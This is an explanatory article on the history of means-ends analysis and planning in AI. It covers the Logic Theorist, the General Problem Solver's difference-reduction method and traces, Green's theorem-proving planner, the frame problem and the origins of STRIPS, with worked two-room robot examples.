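# Means-ends analysis and goal-state planning from the General Problem Solver to STRIPS

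## States, operators and goals

Means-ends analysis and goal-state planning are closely related methods that computer programs use to find a way from the present situation to a desired one. The program holds a description of the situation, a list of possible actions and a goal condition, and it searches for actions that would make the condition true. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the first general program of this kind, the General Problem Solver, in the late 1950s. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published its best-known successor, the robot planner STRIPS, in 1971. Some later arguments about the dangers of advanced AI concern a different sort of machine, which maximizes a number. The early programs make it easier to judge how much that difference matters, because they were small enough for a reader to follow every step.

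### A robot, two rooms and four boxes

Suppose a robot is in a building with two rooms and an open door between them. Room 1 holds the robot and boxes A, B, C and D. Room 2 is empty. The robot can cross to the other room alone or while pushing one box.

A **state** is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as the program represents it. Here it consists of five facts: which room the robot is in, and which room each of the four boxes is in. Each fact has two possible values, so there are 2⁵ = 32 states. A state leaves out anything the programmer did not represent, such as the colour of the boxes.

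An **operator** describes an action that turns one state into another. "Push A from room 1 to room 2" has a **precondition**, which must be true before the operator can apply, and a result. The precondition is that the robot and box A are both in room 1, and the result is that both are in room 2. Counting each direction separately, there are ten operators, eight for pushing and two for walking. The **world model** is the program's description of the current state and of what its operators do. It can be wrong. For example, if a janitor takes box A away, the world model still has it in room 1.

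A **goal condition** is a statement that is true or false of a state, such as "box A is in room 2". The robot reaches the goal when the statement becomes true. A **plan** is a sequence of operators, or a partly ordered set of them, meant to lead from the initial state to the goal. For box A, the plan is a single push. Nilsson recalls, in his foreword to Allen, Hendler and Tate's *Readings in Planning*, that "planning" in early AI meant simplifying a problem, solving the simple version and using the solution to guide work on the original. He and his colleagues at SRI, the Californian institute that produced STRIPS, began to call a detailed program of action a plan only around 1970.

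### One errand, stated twice

A person who wants a robot to move boxes can give it a goal condition, such as "box A is in room 2", or a **quantity to maximize**, such as the number of boxes in room 2. The quantity is a number assigned to each outcome, and a higher number is always better.

Such a number can serve as a **utility function**, which gives each outcome a number expressing how strongly the agent prefers it. The simplest one for this errand counts the boxes that end up in room 2. The numbers are useful when an action can have more than one outcome. Suppose the robot can also load all four boxes onto a trolley, but half the time the trolley jams in the doorway and nothing gets through. **Expected utility** is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The trolley's expected utility is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. Pushing box A across by hand never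 fails and has an expected utility of 1. A robot with one action left and a count to maximize should therefore take the trolley. A robot that only has to get box A into room 2 should push it, since pushing always works and the trolley works half the time.

The goal condition can also be written as a utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome in which the condition is true and 0 to the rest. Expected utility is then the probability of reaching the goal. Goals and utilities are therefore related ways of stating a task, but they differ in other respects.

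Suppose a building contains four boxes. If a robot's goal is the condition that a box has been moved across, one push achieves it, and no further action can make the condition any truer. If the robot is instead scored on the number of boxes moved, it still has reason to move the other three after the first. It stops after the fourth only because no boxes are left, and it would start again if more were delivered, since "the more, the better" sets no number that is enough.

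The count also ranks states that meet the goal equally well. Box A is in room 2 in 16 of the 32 states, and all 16 meet the goal, whether A is there alone or the robot has also moved B, C and D there unnecessarily. Counting boxes sorts these 16 states into four grades. A program that takes whichever of them it finds first is satisficing, Simon's term for accepting any option that meets a set standard.

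Suppose the goal condition is "all four boxes are in room 2", but box D is bolted to the floor, so no plan exists. Moving three boxes fails just as moving none does, so the condition gives the robot no reason to move any. If the robot were instead maximizing the number of boxes in room 2, it would move A, B and C. A programmer could split the goal condition into four and give credit for each part, but the total credit would then be a quantity to maximize. Splitting the condition doesn't always help, either. If the boxes hold the four parts of one machine, having only three in room 2 may be useless.

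### Why blind search fails

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) argued that stating a problem requires a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Having the test does not provide the generator. They pointed out that checkmate is easy to recognize, but nobody has a procedure that simply produces winning chess moves. In the two-room example, the goal condition is the test, and the crudest generator strings operators together and tries the result.

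A slightly harder goal is to have boxes A, B and C in room 2 and the robot back in room 1. The shortest plan has six steps, three pushes with a walk back after each. A generator that uses no information about the problem can put any of the ten operators in each of the six places, which makes 10⁶, or a million, sequences. Only six of them work, one for each order in which the robot can move the three boxes. Newell and Simon describe the general case: if every expression or state leads to B new ones, a search tree of depth D grows as Bᴰ.

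Some of this waste is easy to remove. The robot cannot push a box that is in the other room, and once the generator drops every sequence with an impossible step, 921 of the million are left. But each further trip out and back multiplies the legal sequences by about ten, and at twelve steps there are over a million again. The program could also keep a list of the states it has reached and never examine one twice. That works very well here, with 32 states, but each extra box doubles the number, and a building with twenty boxes has about two million. A faster computer doesn't help much either. With ten operators at every step, a machine ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead in the same time.

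Chess programs of the 1970s sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while grandmasters, according to Newell and Simon, seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that brute force was a poor method even for chess. IBM's Deep Blue proved them wrong about chess in 1997, when it beat the world champion by searching on an enormous scale. Their more general recommendation has held up better. They advised building knowledge of the problem into the generator, so that it produces promising candidates early and leaves out most of the hopeless ones.

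### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Shaw and Simon had already written a program on this principle, the Logic Theorist, in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems of elementary logic from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) describes how Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students first simulated the program by hand, acting as its components. A computer at the RAND Corporation produced the first machine proof in August 1956.

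The terms used for the two rooms also fit theorem proving fairly well. The program starts with axioms and previously proved theorems, the goal is the theorem it has to prove, and the operators are the rules of inference. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) observed in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that these rules are permissive. They determine which steps are legal, but not which legal steps lead to the goal.

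The Logic Theorist dealt with this by working backward from the theorem. It had four methods:

- Substitution looks for a known theorem that becomes the wanted one after a change of variables, or after the exchange of a connective such as "implies" for its definition.
- Detachment starts from a wanted expression B, finds a known theorem of the form "A implies B", and sets out to prove A.
- Forward chaining starts from a wanted "a implies c", finds a known "a implies b", and sets out to prove "b implies c".
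- Backward chaining uses a known "b implies c" instead, and leaves "a implies b" to prove.

Substitution either completed the proof or failed. The other three methods replaced the theorem with a **subgoal**, a condition to achieve on the way to another goal. The program added each subgoal to a list and could apply all four methods to it in turn. A robot planner working this way would start from the goal "box A is in room 2", find the one operator with that result, and make the operator's precondition the next subgoal.

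Newell and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the theorem "p implies p". Substitution fails because the program finds no similar theorem to start from. Detachment needs a theorem that ends in "p implies p". The program makes one by replacing q with "not-p" in "p implies (q or p)", which gives "p implies (not-p or p)". Since "not-p or p" is the definition of "p implies p", the result is "p implies (p implies p)". The subgoal is now to prove p by itself, which is hopeless because p can stand for any sentence, true or false. Later the program tries forward chaining. It already has the theorem "p implies (p or p)", so it needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom, to complete the proof.

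Methods like these are **heuristics**, rules that tend to shorten a search but don't guarantee that it will succeed. In *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956), the RAND report that first described the Logic Theorist, Newell and Simon contrasted them with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily used. With the axioms and earlier theorems in memory, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia*, about half of them in less than a minute each. It also found a shorter proof of one theorem than Whitehead and Russell had printed. Its creators estimated that the best exhaustive procedure they had devised would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the program proved in minutes. That comparison overstates the advantage of heuristics, because in 1960 the logician Hao Wang published a far better systematic procedure, which proved the theorems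 in this whole branch of *Principia* in a few minutes of computing. Heuristics are most useful for problems where no such procedure is known.

In the experiments, much of the saving came from using the goal to rule out attempts before making them. To get "r implies (r or r)" from "p implies (q or p)", a program need only compare the first letters to determine that r must replace p, so it doesn't try any other replacement for p. A quick similarity test, based on features such as the number of distinct variables, left only about a tenth of the stored theorems as candidates for substitution. The program took about twenty seconds to compute these features for the axioms before its first proof, and this reduced its later computing time by about a third.

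Stored theorems could help or hinder the program. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds. With the axioms alone it failed, and with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem it took 15 minutes. But Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with all the earlier theorems in memory and about 15 minutes with only the axioms and one earlier theorem. The larger store had led the program into many more dead ends. The heuristics delayed the explosion in running time but did not eliminate it. Running time still rose steeply with each additional step in a proof, and Newell and colleagues thought the increase might be exponential.

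Recent attempts to run the old code broadly support the general account, but they also revealed faults in the programs. Moews and Shrager found that the 1956 version could loop forever by replacing a variable with an expression containing that variable, and that it had no means of printing a proof. In an earlier paper, also called *Executable Archaeology*, Shrager (2026) ran a teaching version from 1963 and obtained 16 proofs in 23 attempts, close to the original success rate. But that version contains a faulty chaining rule and even yields a "proof" of Theorem 2.13, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained was beyond the Logic Theorist, so each of its proofs needs checking.

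Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theorist to prove theorems, and only afterwards offered it as a theory of how people solve problems. To improve the theory, they asked human subjects to think aloud while working on logic problems. Those experiments led them to means-ends analysis and, through it, to the General Problem Solver. In means-ends analysis, the solver finds a difference between the current state and the goal, then picks an operator that reduces it.

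## How the General Problem Solver reduces differences

Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated means-ends analysis with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is one of distance, and his car reduces distance. But the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but nobody there knows that he needs one, so he has to tell them, which he can do by telephone. The example comes from their account of the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which the magazine Computers and Automation published in 1959, the month after they presented it at a conference in Paris.

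Whenever an action requires something the parent lacks, he first works on getting it. This requires him to detect differences and know which actions affect each one. The method also assumes that some differences are harder to remove than others. A solver should work on a hard difference first, even if that creates easier ones, because it can remove those later.

### Three types of goal

GPS implements this reasoning with three types of goal and a method for each. Its creators called the things it works on "objects" because they may be formulas as well as situations, but they serve as states.

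- To transform A into B, the program compares the two. If they are identical, it has finished. Otherwise it picks the most important difference and sets up the goal of reducing it. If that produces a new state C, it sets up the goal of transforming C into B.
- To reduce difference D between A and B, the program looks for an operator that affects D and sets up the goal of applying it to A.
- To apply operator Q to A, the program compares A with the form that the operator requires. If A fits, the program carries out the operation. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming A into something that fits.

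The methods call one another. A transform goal leads to a reduce goal, which leads to an apply goal, which may lead to another transform goal whose target is the operator's precondition. For the parent, the precondition of driving is a working car, so "make the car work" becomes a problem of the same type as "get to the nursery school", and the same method handles both. This is recursion, and it lets three short methods build a long chain of subgoals.

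A chain like that could go on forever, so GPS evaluates each goal before attempting it. The user ranks the differences by difficulty, and GPS rejects any subgoal of reducing a difference that is no easier than the one it is already trying to reduce. Each subgoal in the chain must therefore address an easier difference than the one above it, and since the ranking is finite, the chain has to end.

The underlying principle is to replace a goal with a set of easier goals. Newell, Shaw and Simon warned that this is only a heuristic and less obvious than it looks. They pointed out in *Computers and Automation* that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it.

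### What GPS needs to know about logic

The three methods contain nothing about logic, so the researchers had to supply the subject separately. The objects are expressions made of letters and signs, where · means "and", v means "or", ⊃ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". Two "nots" in a row cancel out. The operators are twelve rules for rewriting expressions, of which these seven matter here:

| Rule | What it does |
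|---|---|
| R1 | Swaps the sides of an "and" or an "or": A·B becomes B·A |
| R2 | Turns A ⊃ B into ¬B ⊃ ¬A |
| R5 | Turns A v B into ¬(¬A·¬B), or back |
| R6 | Turns A ⊃ B into ¬A v B, or back |
| R7 | Turns (A v B)·(A v C) into A v (B·C), or back |
| R8 | Keeps one side of an "and": A·B becomes A, or becomes B |
| R12 | Combines A ⊃ B and B ⊃ C into A ⊃ C |

GPS can detect six kinds of difference between two expressions. From most to least important, they are:

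- a letter that occurs in only one of them
- a letter that occurs more often in one than in the other
- a "not" in front of only one of them
- different connectives, such as "implies" and "or"
- different grouping by brackets
- a different order of the parts

A missing letter counts as worse than a surplus one. Any difference between two whole expressions also outranks any difference inside their parts.

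The **table of connections** lists the operators (rules) that can change each difference, so the program never has to try all twelve. A difference of order leads to R1, for example, and a difference of connective leads to R5 and R6. The researchers wrote this table themselves, but said a program could easily work it out by comparing the two sides of each rule. The two sides of R1, for instance, differ only in order.

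### A proof in sixteen goals

In one of the printed examples, GPS has to turn R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q v P)·R. In words, it starts from "R, and if not P then Q" and has to reach "Q or P, and R". The table below gives the whole run. L1 is the starting expression, L0 is the target, and L2 to L4 are the expressions GPS produces on the way.

| Goal | Serves goal | What the program tries to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
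| 1 | – | Transform L1 into L0 | Order of the two halves differs |
| 2 | 1 | Reduce the difference of order | Finds R1 |
| 3 | 2 | Apply R1 to L1 | Compares L1 with what R1 requires |
| 4 | 3 | Transform L1 into the form R1 requires | Fits; produces L2: (¬P ⊃ Q)·R |
| 5 | 1 | Transform L2 into L0 | Connective differs in the left half |
| 6 | 5 | Reduce the difference of connective | Finds R5 |
| 7 | 6 | Apply R5 to the left half | Compares it with what R5 requires |
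| 8 | 7 | Transform the left half into the form R5 requires | Connective differs |
| 9 | 8 | Reduce the difference of connective | Rejected: no easier than goal 6 |
| 10 | 6 | Apply R6 to the left half | Compares it with what R6 requires |
| 11 | 10 | Transform the left half into the form R6 requires | Fits; produces L3: (P v Q)·R |
| 12 | 5 | Transform L3 into L0 | Order differs in the left half |
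| 13 | 12 | Reduce the difference of order | Finds R1 |
| 14 | 13 | Apply R1 to the left half | Compares it with what R1 requires |
| 15 | 14 | Transform the left half into the form R1 requires | Fits; produces L4: (Q v P)·R |
| 16 | 12 | Transform L4 into L0 | Identical; proof complete |

The proof itself has only three steps, R1, R6 and R1 again. The other entries show how the program found them.

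In Goal 2 the program deals with order first, even though order is the least important difference on the list, because a difference in the whole expression outranks a difference in a part. R is at the wrong end of the whole expression, while the wrong connective is inside one half.

Goal 9 shows how the ranking prevents a loop. The program is trying to remove an "implies", and the table lists R5 for this. But R5 in the direction the program tries applies to an "or", so the program would first have to remove the "implies", which is the problem it started with. Accepting that subgoal would lead it back to the same table entry and to R5 again. The program rejects the subgoal because the new difference is no easier than the old one, and moves on to R6, which works.

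GPS also had a planning method, in the older sense of "planning" that Nilsson described. It simplifies a problem by ignoring connectives, negations and the order of parts. Rules R1, R2, R5 and R6 then change nothing, so only the more substantial operations remain. In the problem above, the two expressions become identical, since each consists of R and a pair containing P and Q. The method helps only with harder problems, where the simplified solution can guide the full proof.

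The program used the same three methods and ranking to prove the trigonometric identity (tan + cot)·sin·cos = 1, with 33 goals and subgoals. To switch subjects, the researchers supplied new expressions and operators and dropped two kinds of difference that ordinary algebraic notation takes care of. They also replaced the table by having the program compare the current expression with the result of each operator.

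### Nineteen goals and a circle

Newell and Simon published a less successful run in *GPS, A Program that Simulates Human Thought* (1961). The program had to turn (R ⊃ ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q) into ¬(¬Q·P). The most important difference was that R appeared only in the first expression, so goal 2 was to delete R.

R8 can remove half of an "and", and the program tried removing each half. Keeping the left half gave R ⊃ ¬P, which has no Q, and keeping the right half gave ¬R ⊃ Q, which has no P. Both times, the program rejected the next subgoal, adding the missing letter, because a missing letter is the most serious difference in the ranking, more serious than the surplus R it was trying to delete.

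That took eight goals. With goal 9 the program turned to R7, which merges two occurrences of a letter into one. R7 needs an expression of the form (A v B)·(A v C), so both halves must be "or" expressions. The program used R6 on the left half to get (¬R v ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q), then on the right half to get (¬R v ¬P)·(R v Q).

R7 failed again, this time because the two halves of the expression must begin with the same term, but the left began with ¬R and the right with R. Goal 16 was to change the sign of the R on the right. The program found that R6 changes signs, applied it to the right half, and got (¬R v ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q).

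R6 had undone its own earlier effect and returned the program to the expression it had produced at goal 11. The program had no check for such repeats, so it stored the expression under a new name and tried R7 on it again. R7 failed as before because of the "implies" in the right half. The program rejected goal 19, which was to change that connective, found nothing more to try under goals 16, 13 and 10, and abandoned this line of search.

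A list of the expressions already produced would have revealed the loop immediately, just as a list of visited states does for the robot with two rooms. The version of the program that Newell documented two years later includes a test for identical goals.

The run has another weakness. A seven-step proof was available through the two expressions that GPS abandoned at the beginning. R8 yields R ⊃ ¬P and ¬R ⊃ Q. R2 turns R ⊃ ¬P into P ⊃ ¬R, which R12 combines with ¬R ⊃ Q to give P ⊃ Q, eliminating R. R6, R5 and R1 then convert P ⊃ Q into the target. GPS evaluated the two expressions separately and counted each as a step backward because it lacked a letter. It could not detect that one expression lacked something another available expression supplied.

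### One student thinking aloud

Newell and Simon had chosen this problem because a student at an engineering college had also worked on it. They tested GPS as a theory of human thinking by comparing its trace with what he said. He did not know that the task was logic. He had twelve rules for rewriting strings of symbols, a starting expression and a target on a blackboard, and instructions to think aloud. When he asked for a rule, the experimenter applied it and wrote the result on the board. Newell and Simon then looked for a goal in the trace to match each remark in the transcript.

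The opening of his attempt follows the trace closely. He first considered R8, then dropped it because he would lose either the Q or the P. Next he looked for a way to remove the "implies" signs so that he could use R7, and chose R6 to do it. He then found that one R needed a "not" in front of it, the same obstacle that GPS met at goal 16.

GPS and the student also differed in smaller ways. GPS applied R8 to each side in turn and wrote out both results before rejecting them, while the student dismissed both possibilities in one remark and never asked for R8. He also asked for R6 on both halves at once, whereas GPS changed the left half and then the right.

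GPS and the student differed most clearly in how they handled the obstacle. GPS applied R6 again to the current expression. The student decided that he should have applied R6 only to the left half, and had the experimenter go back and do that. Both ended with the same expression, (¬R v ¬P)·(¬R ⊃ Q). Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in their program corresponds to the student's correction of his earlier step. They suggested that he saw that a second use of R6 would only undo the first, and preferred to fix the original mistake. GPS could not have detected this, because it did not examine its own history. The student then tried R7, ran into the remaining "implies", and said that he was lost.

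Newell and colleagues had already explained, when they described the Logic Theorist, that a program serving as a theory of behaviour describes one organism in one class of situations, and that someone has to modify the program when either changes. A good match with one student therefore shows that a few simple processes are enough to produce a stretch of thinking that looks human. Before 1960 many psychologists would have doubted even that. The match doesn't show that other people use the same processes, or that this student would use them on a different problem.

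The test was also easier than it may appear. GPS was developed from earlier students' transcripts, so its resemblance to one more student is partly a result of the design. And an investigator has to interpret a remark such as "I can't do that" before matching it to a goal in the trace, which leaves room for generous readings. The disagreement over R6 is therefore valuable, because it identifies a particular human ability that the program lacked.

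### Later views of the method as psychology

Newell and Simon extended the approach in their book *Human Problem Solving* (1972), and it dominated research on the subject for about two decades. Stellan Ohlsson, who went to Carnegie Mellon University to learn the method from them, later asked why psychologists had stopped using it. In *The Problems with Problem Solving*, Ohlsson (2012) blames the difficulty of combining results. The method produces an explanation of how one person solved one problem. Another person may solve the same problem completely differently, and researchers can't average two strategies as they would two reaction times.

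The work was also slow. Ohlsson estimates that one attempt at a problem could take 10 to 30 hours to analyse. The 1972 book has a 95-page analysis of a 20-minute recording of a person solving an arithmetic puzzle, and Ohlsson needed 46 pages for a four-minute recording. Each analysis showed again that a program could reproduce a person's steps, and researchers learned less each time. Ohlsson came to think that fitting a program to every move one person makes amounts to explaining accidents.

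Ohlsson also objects that GPS's central method is less general than the program's name suggests. He cites James Greeno's 1974 study of a puzzle in which hobbits and orcs have to cross a river. Greeno found that people solved it in short runs of correct forward moves, which GPS, with its stack of subgoals, explained poorly. Ohlsson also points out that someone has to write a new table of connections for every type of task. A person could only have learned such a table from experience, but GPS was supposed to explain how people solve problems they have no experience with.

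John Anderson, also of Carnegie Mellon, was much more favourable. In *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993), he calls means-ends analysis apparently the leading human method of solving problems, and he suspects that people and other primates are born with it. His main example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One person, whose words David Neves recorded in 1977, began with the largest disk that was out of place, disk 4. Disk 3 was in its way, so he decided to move disk 3, and then found that disk 1 was in the way of that. GPS would proceed in the same way, starting from the most important difference, finding an operator, and turning whatever blocks the operator into a subgoal.

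Anderson also reports that, in experiments with Nicholas Kushmerick, the time people took over a move in this puzzle correlated strongly with the number of subgoals they had to set up before making it. This is better evidence than a transcript because it covers many moves and nobody has to interpret a remark. But the Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case. Its rules ensure that every large disk has smaller ones to clear away first, so almost any sensible solver will set up subgoals in that order.

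Anderson offers an explanation for why people don't appear to use subgoals in some puzzles. Means-ends analysis produces subgoals only when an operator has an unmet precondition. Where the available moves rarely have one, the method looks like a simple preference for moves that bring the solver closer to the goal. This explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, since solvers can count as examples of it whether or not they set subgoals. Anderson agrees with Ohlsson that individual variation is a serious problem. In his own research, more than 100 students solved over 100 programming exercises, and they took different routes, made occasional errors and varied widely in how long they spent on the same step. A program that always does the same thing in the same situation cannot reproduce this variation.

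The two reviews disagree less about the evidence than about its importance. Both report that people sometimes work backward through subgoals and sometimes just move toward the goal. Ohlsson still regards the broader idea, that people use heuristics to search among possible states, as the centre of what psychologists know about unfamiliar problems. The claim that all such searches rely on one strategy, with one set of details, has not held up.

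### How general was it?

The program was called "general" because its methods were kept separate from the facts about a subject, so in principle a user could replace the facts without changing the methods. Newell's *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (1963) gives the size of each part in words of computer memory. The core, which refers only to abstract "objects" and "operators", took about 4,700 words. The part for logic took 2,100 more, and the part for another task, missionaries and cannibals, took 900.

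In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, the source of Greeno's hobbits and orcs, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. A state consists of the number of missionaries on the near bank, the number of cannibals there and the position of the boat. This gives only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, as many as for the robot and its four boxes, and the rule about eating excludes some of them.

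Even so, a programmer had to supply a good deal. Each logic rule consists of a pattern to look for and a pattern to replace it with, so the core could apply the rules directly. A boat trip did not fit that form, so the new part included a special routine to carry out crossings. It also included a test of whether a situation was permissible, which applied the rule about eating. About 600 of the 900 words were routines of this sort, and the other 300 were data.

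Newell's guide has a checklist of eighteen entries for adding a new subject. They include the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences, a routine that compares two objects, and one that checks whether two objects are identical. Some entries only concern printing, but the core program left much of the work to whoever added the subject. It could select the next subgoal, but it could not distinguish two situations until someone had programmed the comparison.

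Memory also limited GPS. Each goal took 100 to 150 words, and the machine had at most 16,000 words of working space, so it could hold little more than a hundred goals at once. The first version had run on a computer with 4,096 words in total, less than the program's core alone needed by 1963.

George Ernst and Allen Newell made the fullest test of generality in their book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They rebuilt the program to accept a wider range of problems and gave it eleven tasks. These included missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, symbolic integration, proving a theorem of predicate calculus, parsing sentences, completing letter series, and measuring out water with two jugs. GPS solved problems in ten of the eleven. The exception was finding a walk that crosses each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, which Leonhard Euler had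 proved impossible in the eighteenth century.

This was an achievement because the tasks have little in common on the surface and earlier programs had usually been built for one subject. But the problems were small, and special-purpose programs could do much better on some of them. Ernst and Newell were testing how many kinds of problem one program could represent, and did not claim it solved them especially well. Their result also depends on how much of the solution a person had already put into the description of each task. Someone had to decide what counted as a state, which differences mattered and in what order to reduce them.

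### When the differences are badly chosen

The ranking matters as much as the rest of the description, and the example of the robot with two rooms shows why. Suppose the robot and all the boxes are in room 1, and the goal is to have boxes A and B in room 2. The two kinds of difference are a box in the wrong room and the robot in the wrong room.

If the user ranks a box's position as a harder difference than the robot's position, GPS finds a three-step plan. It first pushes box A from room 1 to room 2. Box B is still in room 1, so GPS tries to push it, but the robot is now in room 2 and must be in room 1 for the push. Because the robot's position is the easier difference, GPS accepts the subgoal of moving the robot back, then pushes B into room 2.

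If the user ranks the robot's position as harder, the program pushes A across and then stops. To push B it would have to change the robot's position, and it accepts a subgoal only if it is easier than the goal above it. Ranking the two as equal therefore has the same effect. The solution is only two steps away, but the program reports failure, and the user can't tell this from a problem that has no solution.

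A difference should rank as hard if removing it requires many other things to be in place, and as easy if the solver can remove it without disturbing anything harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, this rule puts the largest disk first. If the smallest disk came first, GPS would move it to the target peg at once and then would not move it away again to let the next disk through.

Errors in the table of connections cause other problems. If the table omits the link between the robot's position and walking, the program can detect that the robot is in the wrong room but finds no operator to move it. If the table links every difference to every operator, the program has to try them all.

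Sometimes the problem lies in the choice of differences, and ranking them differently won't fix it. In missionaries and cannibals, the natural difference is the number of people still on the near bank. The shortest solutions take eleven crossings, and after the fifth, four people are on the far bank. The sixth must bring one missionary and one cannibal back, because every other return trip either leaves somebody in danger or undoes the fifth crossing. By the natural measure this is the worst move available, and a solver that has to get closer to the goal with every move will never make it. Anderson notes that people are also very reluctant to make a move that takes them temporarily further from the goal.

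A user can avoid these failures by understanding how the parts of the problem depend on each other, but that is much of the work of solving it. STRIPS, which also used means-ends analysis, reduced the user's work by finding relevant operators from descriptions of their effects, so nobody had to write a separate table.

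## Describing actions so that a robot can plan

Three values completely describe a state in missionaries and cannibals. A robot that moves boxes around a building needs far more information, which may include which rooms a door joins, where each box is, whether a light is on or which way the robot is facing, depending on the errand. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, pointed out that a simple table or list is usually enough to represent the state of a puzzle but not a robot's world. Their test world, a corridor with four rooms, three boxes and a light switch, took 29 statements to describe, and they expected later worlds to need hundreds.

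They wrote these statements in first-order logic, a formal language for objects and the relations between them. AT(BOX1, b) means that box 1 is at location b, and ATR(a) means that the robot is at location a. Unlike a table of such facts, first-order logic can also express general statements using "for all" and "there is". One general statement, that a door connecting room y to room z also connects z to y, saves the programmer from entering every door twice. Another rules out an object's being in two places at once. Goal conditions can be general too, so "there is a box at location b" lets the planner choose which box to use.

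The program checks whether a goal condition or a precondition is true by trying to prove it from the statements in the world model. Nilsson and Fikes chose first-order logic mainly because programs that could find such proofs already existed, as they explained in *STRIPS* (1970), a technical note written before the program was complete.

### Green's planner

Cordell Green of SRI had already used QA3, a theorem prover he wrote, to make plans. *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (Green, 1969) treats states as objects that formulas can refer to. Every fact that may change includes a term for the state, so AT(box, b, s1) means that the box is at b in state s1. An action is a function from one state to another, so push(box, b, c, s) is the state that results when the robot, in state s, pushes the box from b to c.

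His first example has three axioms:

1. The box is at b in state s1.
2. For every state s, if the box is at b in s, it is at c in push(box, b, c, s).
3. For every state s, if the box is at c in s, it is at d in push(box, c, d, s).

The task is to get the box to d. Green stated this to QA3 as the theorem that there is a state in which the box is at d. QA3 proves theorems by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. Alongside the assumption, it keeps a record of the goal state, which it fills in as the proof goes on.

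| Step in the proof | State recorded so far |
|---|---|
| Assume that the box is not at d in any state s | s |
| By axiom 3, it is then not at c in any state, since a push from c would bring it to d | push(box, c, d, s) |
| By axiom 2, it is then not at b in any state either | push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s)) |
| But by axiom 1 it is at b in s1, which is a contradiction | push(box, c, d, push(box, b, c, s1)) |

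The last expression names the state that QA3 has proved to exist. Reading it from the inside outwards gives the plan, which is to push the box from b to c and then from c to d.

A proof that the goal is reachable doesn't always yield a usable plan. In another of Green's examples, a machine starts at a, and its first action takes it to either b or c, but the axioms don't specify which. One action leads from b to the goal, and a different one leads there from c. QA3 proves that the machine can reach the goal, but its answer is only that one of two sequences will work. To get a plan the machine could follow, Green had to add axioms for testing where it is and choosing the next action accordingly.

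The method was very general. The same theorem prover wrote a small program that sorts two numbers. It also solved the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, generating 98 formulas and keeping only 25. But several people had tried to describe the puzzle to QA3, and many of their descriptions led to no solution. As with GPS, success depended a good deal on how the person stated the problem.

### The frame problem

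Nilsson and Fikes criticized Green's planner, QA3, for combining two kinds of search that have little to do with each other. A planner has to search for the right actions, each of which leads to a new state. It also has to search for proofs about a single state, for example that a certain door leads to the room where the box is. QA3 did both in one large proof and chose its next step mostly by the form of the formulas. Nilsson and Fikes considered this grossly inefficient, and it was hard to give the program advice that applied to only one of the searches.

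They thought the other fault more serious. Suppose the robot walks from a to b while a box stands at c. Green's axiom for walking puts the robot at b in the new state, goto(a, b, s). Anyone would add that the box is still at c. But the axioms only place it at c in the old state, and they don't rule out that walking moves boxes. The user therefore has to supply another axiom:

*For all u, x, y, z and s: if u is an object and is at x in state s, then u is at x in goto(y, z, s).*

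Such statements later became known as frame axioms. The **frame problem**, as John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had named it, is the problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. In *The Frame Problem in the 1980s*, a set of working notes, McCarthy (1980) explains that they had thought of attaching the independent aspects of the world to a "frame of reference", like the coordinate systems of physics.

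According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a world with M actions and N properties generally needs almost M × N frame axioms. The four-room corridor has seven operators and seven kinds of fact that can change, which makes 49 pairs. In 33 of these pairs, the operator does not affect that kind of fact, so Green's method would need at least 33 frame axioms for a very small building.

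The axioms stating what each action leaves unchanged are tedious to write and even harder to use. If the robot walks five times before it pushes a box, the proof needs five separate steps to establish that the box is still where it was, and the same is true of every other fact the plan relies on. Green had described this difficulty himself, as had Bertram Raphael, another member of the group. In *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, Raphael (1970) added that the most natural way to describe a task sometimes made it impractical to solve. In a second note, *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, Raphael (1970) offered no solution and asked readers for suggestions.

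Classical logic makes it difficult to use the obvious remedy, a single axiom that everything else stays the same, because adding a statement never cancels a conclusion that earlier statements support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. If someone later adds an axiom for objects that land in a pot of paint, it contradicts the rule instead of creating an exception to it.

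### Two traditions at one institute

Fikes came to SRI in 1969 from Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon worked, and brought the methods of GPS with him. Nilsson's group was committed to logic. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that no theory was then available for stating what normally stays the same, and that they did not invent one. They wanted a working planner for the robot Shakey and were frustrated by the technical difficulties, so they settled for what they call an "ad hoc" description of actions and kept logic for describing individual states.

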